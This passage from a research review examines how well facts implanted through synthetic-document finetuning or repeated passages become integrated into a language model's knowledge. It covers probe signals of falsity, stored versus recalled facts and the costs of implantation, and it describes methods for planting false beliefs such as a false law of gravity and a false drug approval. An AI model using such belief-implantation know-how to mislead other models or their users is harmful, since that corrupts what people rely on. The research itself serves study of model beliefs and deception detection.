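| Trained on synthetic documents about one claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on synthetic documents about one claim | Claims used to train other models | 0.324 |

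After a model was trained on a false claim, that claim produced no stronger a signal of falsity than a true fact did in the original model. The signal for other false claims also fell by about 40%, so some of the change wasn't specific to the implanted claim. This agrees with the separate finding that such training makes invented things seem more real. But the signal fell almost to zero only for the claim the model had learned.

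The readout has the same weakness as the standard probe, since a model can show almost no internal sign that a claim is false and still readily give it up. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained on about 1,000 facts, each stated in the prompt, gave almost identical readings for false and true facts stated there (0.013 and 0.010). But when a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the model still asserted it at the end of only 47% of conversations. The reading for an individual fact also didn't predict whether the model would keep it.

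The original lens still seems to work after finetuning, since fitting a new lens to each trained model gave nearly the same results. However, the method counts only words from a chosen list, and a model might represent doubt in a form that doesn't make those words more likely.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

Knowledge from pretraining isn't perfectly integrated either, so comparing updated knowledge to it sets a lower standard than it might seem. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can supply it after reading the text that precedes it in its article, either by completing the original sentence or by answering a question. They count the fact as known only if the model can answer all four of their questions about it without that text. To pass each task or question, the model must get more than half of its gradable answers right.

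Larger models store many more facts, but they don't necessarily recall them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. Without written reasoning, the share it stored but couldn't recall reached 40%. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of the articles and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it stored, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

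The gap between storing and knowing a fact partly reflects the test rules. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time. The preceding text also gives clues that help with guessing, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess. But the same rules applied to popular and rare facts, so they don't easily explain why the two groups differed so much more in recall than in storage.

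This suggests that pretrained knowledge also relies on context, at least for obscure facts. An update shouldn't count as unusually isolated just because the model needs some help to recall the new facts, as it did with late facts in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

Having a model reason in writing can help distinguish facts it has stored from facts it never learned. In models built to reason this way, reasoning recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that didn't count as stored, but a far larger share of those that did. If reasoning also recovered facts from an edited passage, the model probably stored them but had trouble recalling them. If neither reasoning nor the preceding text helped, the model may never have learned the fact.

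### From thousands of documents to one passage

The success of training on synthetic documents doesn't carry over to training on a single passage. The synthetic documents contained about 20 million tokens supporting each claim. An edit by Zhou and colleagues repeated a passage of roughly 100 tokens, for a total of at most about 2,500. The synthetic documents therefore provided about 8,000 times as much text per claim, with far more varied descriptions.

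Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and more documents helped with egregious claims. When Slocum and colleagues repeated a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps, belief in plausible claims was just as strong. For one egregious claim, about a supposed convention in computer code, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%. But even 2,000 different documents provide far more variety than one passage repeated many times.

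Li and Goyal's experiment lies between these extremes, with five news articles per change. Its models rarely used the new facts when answering indirect questions. Those models were smaller and the questions were different, so the two studies can't show exactly how much text is enough. Together, they suggest that a model needs many more than five documents before it applies a new fact widely, although better training methods might reduce the number.

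Writing the documents for one claim cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. At those rates, a thousand updates would cost $16,000 to $80,000, not counting training. In most of their experiments, they implanted one claim per model. For the stricter probe test, they implanted 40 facts together, but they measured how the model represented the facts rather than whether it could use them all in new tasks.

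### How far an update can be integrated

The best evidence for integration is that claims learned from synthetic documents affect a model's answers to prompts very unlike the training text. All the documents were in English, but the models' answers reflected the claims just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Recall of a particular wording can't easily explain this. The claims were also at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones, across sizes from 1 to 72 billion weights.

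An update doesn't need to change the weights much to affect more than a few prompts. Slocum and colleagues usually trained LoRA adapters of rank 64, but rank-1 adapters, which can change each matrix they modify along only one direction, also worked well after ten passes over the documents.

The claims often fail to fit with the model's other knowledge, which is evidence against integration. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. It seems to have kept both laws and used whichever one fit the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also report that most of their individually trained models couldn't maintain a consistent account of a world in which the claim they were trained on was true.

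Models can also overuse an implanted claim. Those trained without the marker and the web texts brought up their claim in conversations that had little to do with it. One model, trained on a false account of the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Integrating a fact includes knowing when it is irrelevant, and tests that only count how often a model uses a claim can miss this failure.

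A model with well-connected knowledge of physics should resist a false law of gravity, because the law conflicts with so much else it knows. Resistance to egregious claims is therefore evidence that the model's older knowledge is connected, which makes these failures less damaging to the case for integration. The model's acceptance of the new law in some contexts is a serious failure.

Integration is therefore better measured in degrees:

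| How the model learned the claim | Direct questions | Use in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, repeated | Modest gains, mostly for early facts | Not measured by Zhou and colleagues |
| Many paraphrases of one description | Good | Weaker than with varied documents |
| Thousands of varied documents, plausible claim | Good | Good |
| Thousands of varied documents, egregious claim | Mixed | Mixed |

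Even a model at the top of this scale might store a claim as many separate associations that together cover most of the prompts researchers try, rather than as one unified representation. This would explain why document variety matters so much, and it would fit the evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a similar problem with attributing beliefs and intentions. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. To tell which, they recommend changing the circumstances, for example by seeing what the dog does when its owner is clearly skeptical. They do the same with language models by varying the prompt, but warn that current models may not have beliefs definite enough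 for any test to identify.

One such test would be to correct an implanted claim in a single context. After a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, researchers could train it briefly to answer "350°F" to one direct question, then repeat the oven, safety and budget tests. The answers should tend to change together if they all depend on one representation, while most should stay the same if they depend on separate associations. Researchers would need to interpret the result carefully, because the correction could also revive the model's original knowledge about baking.

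Requiring a single representation is too strict a test of whether an update is integrated, because pretrained facts might not pass it either. A developer who wants a model to act on new information may be satisfied with associations that cover enough situations. But a user could encounter a situation that the associations don't cover and the developer never tested.
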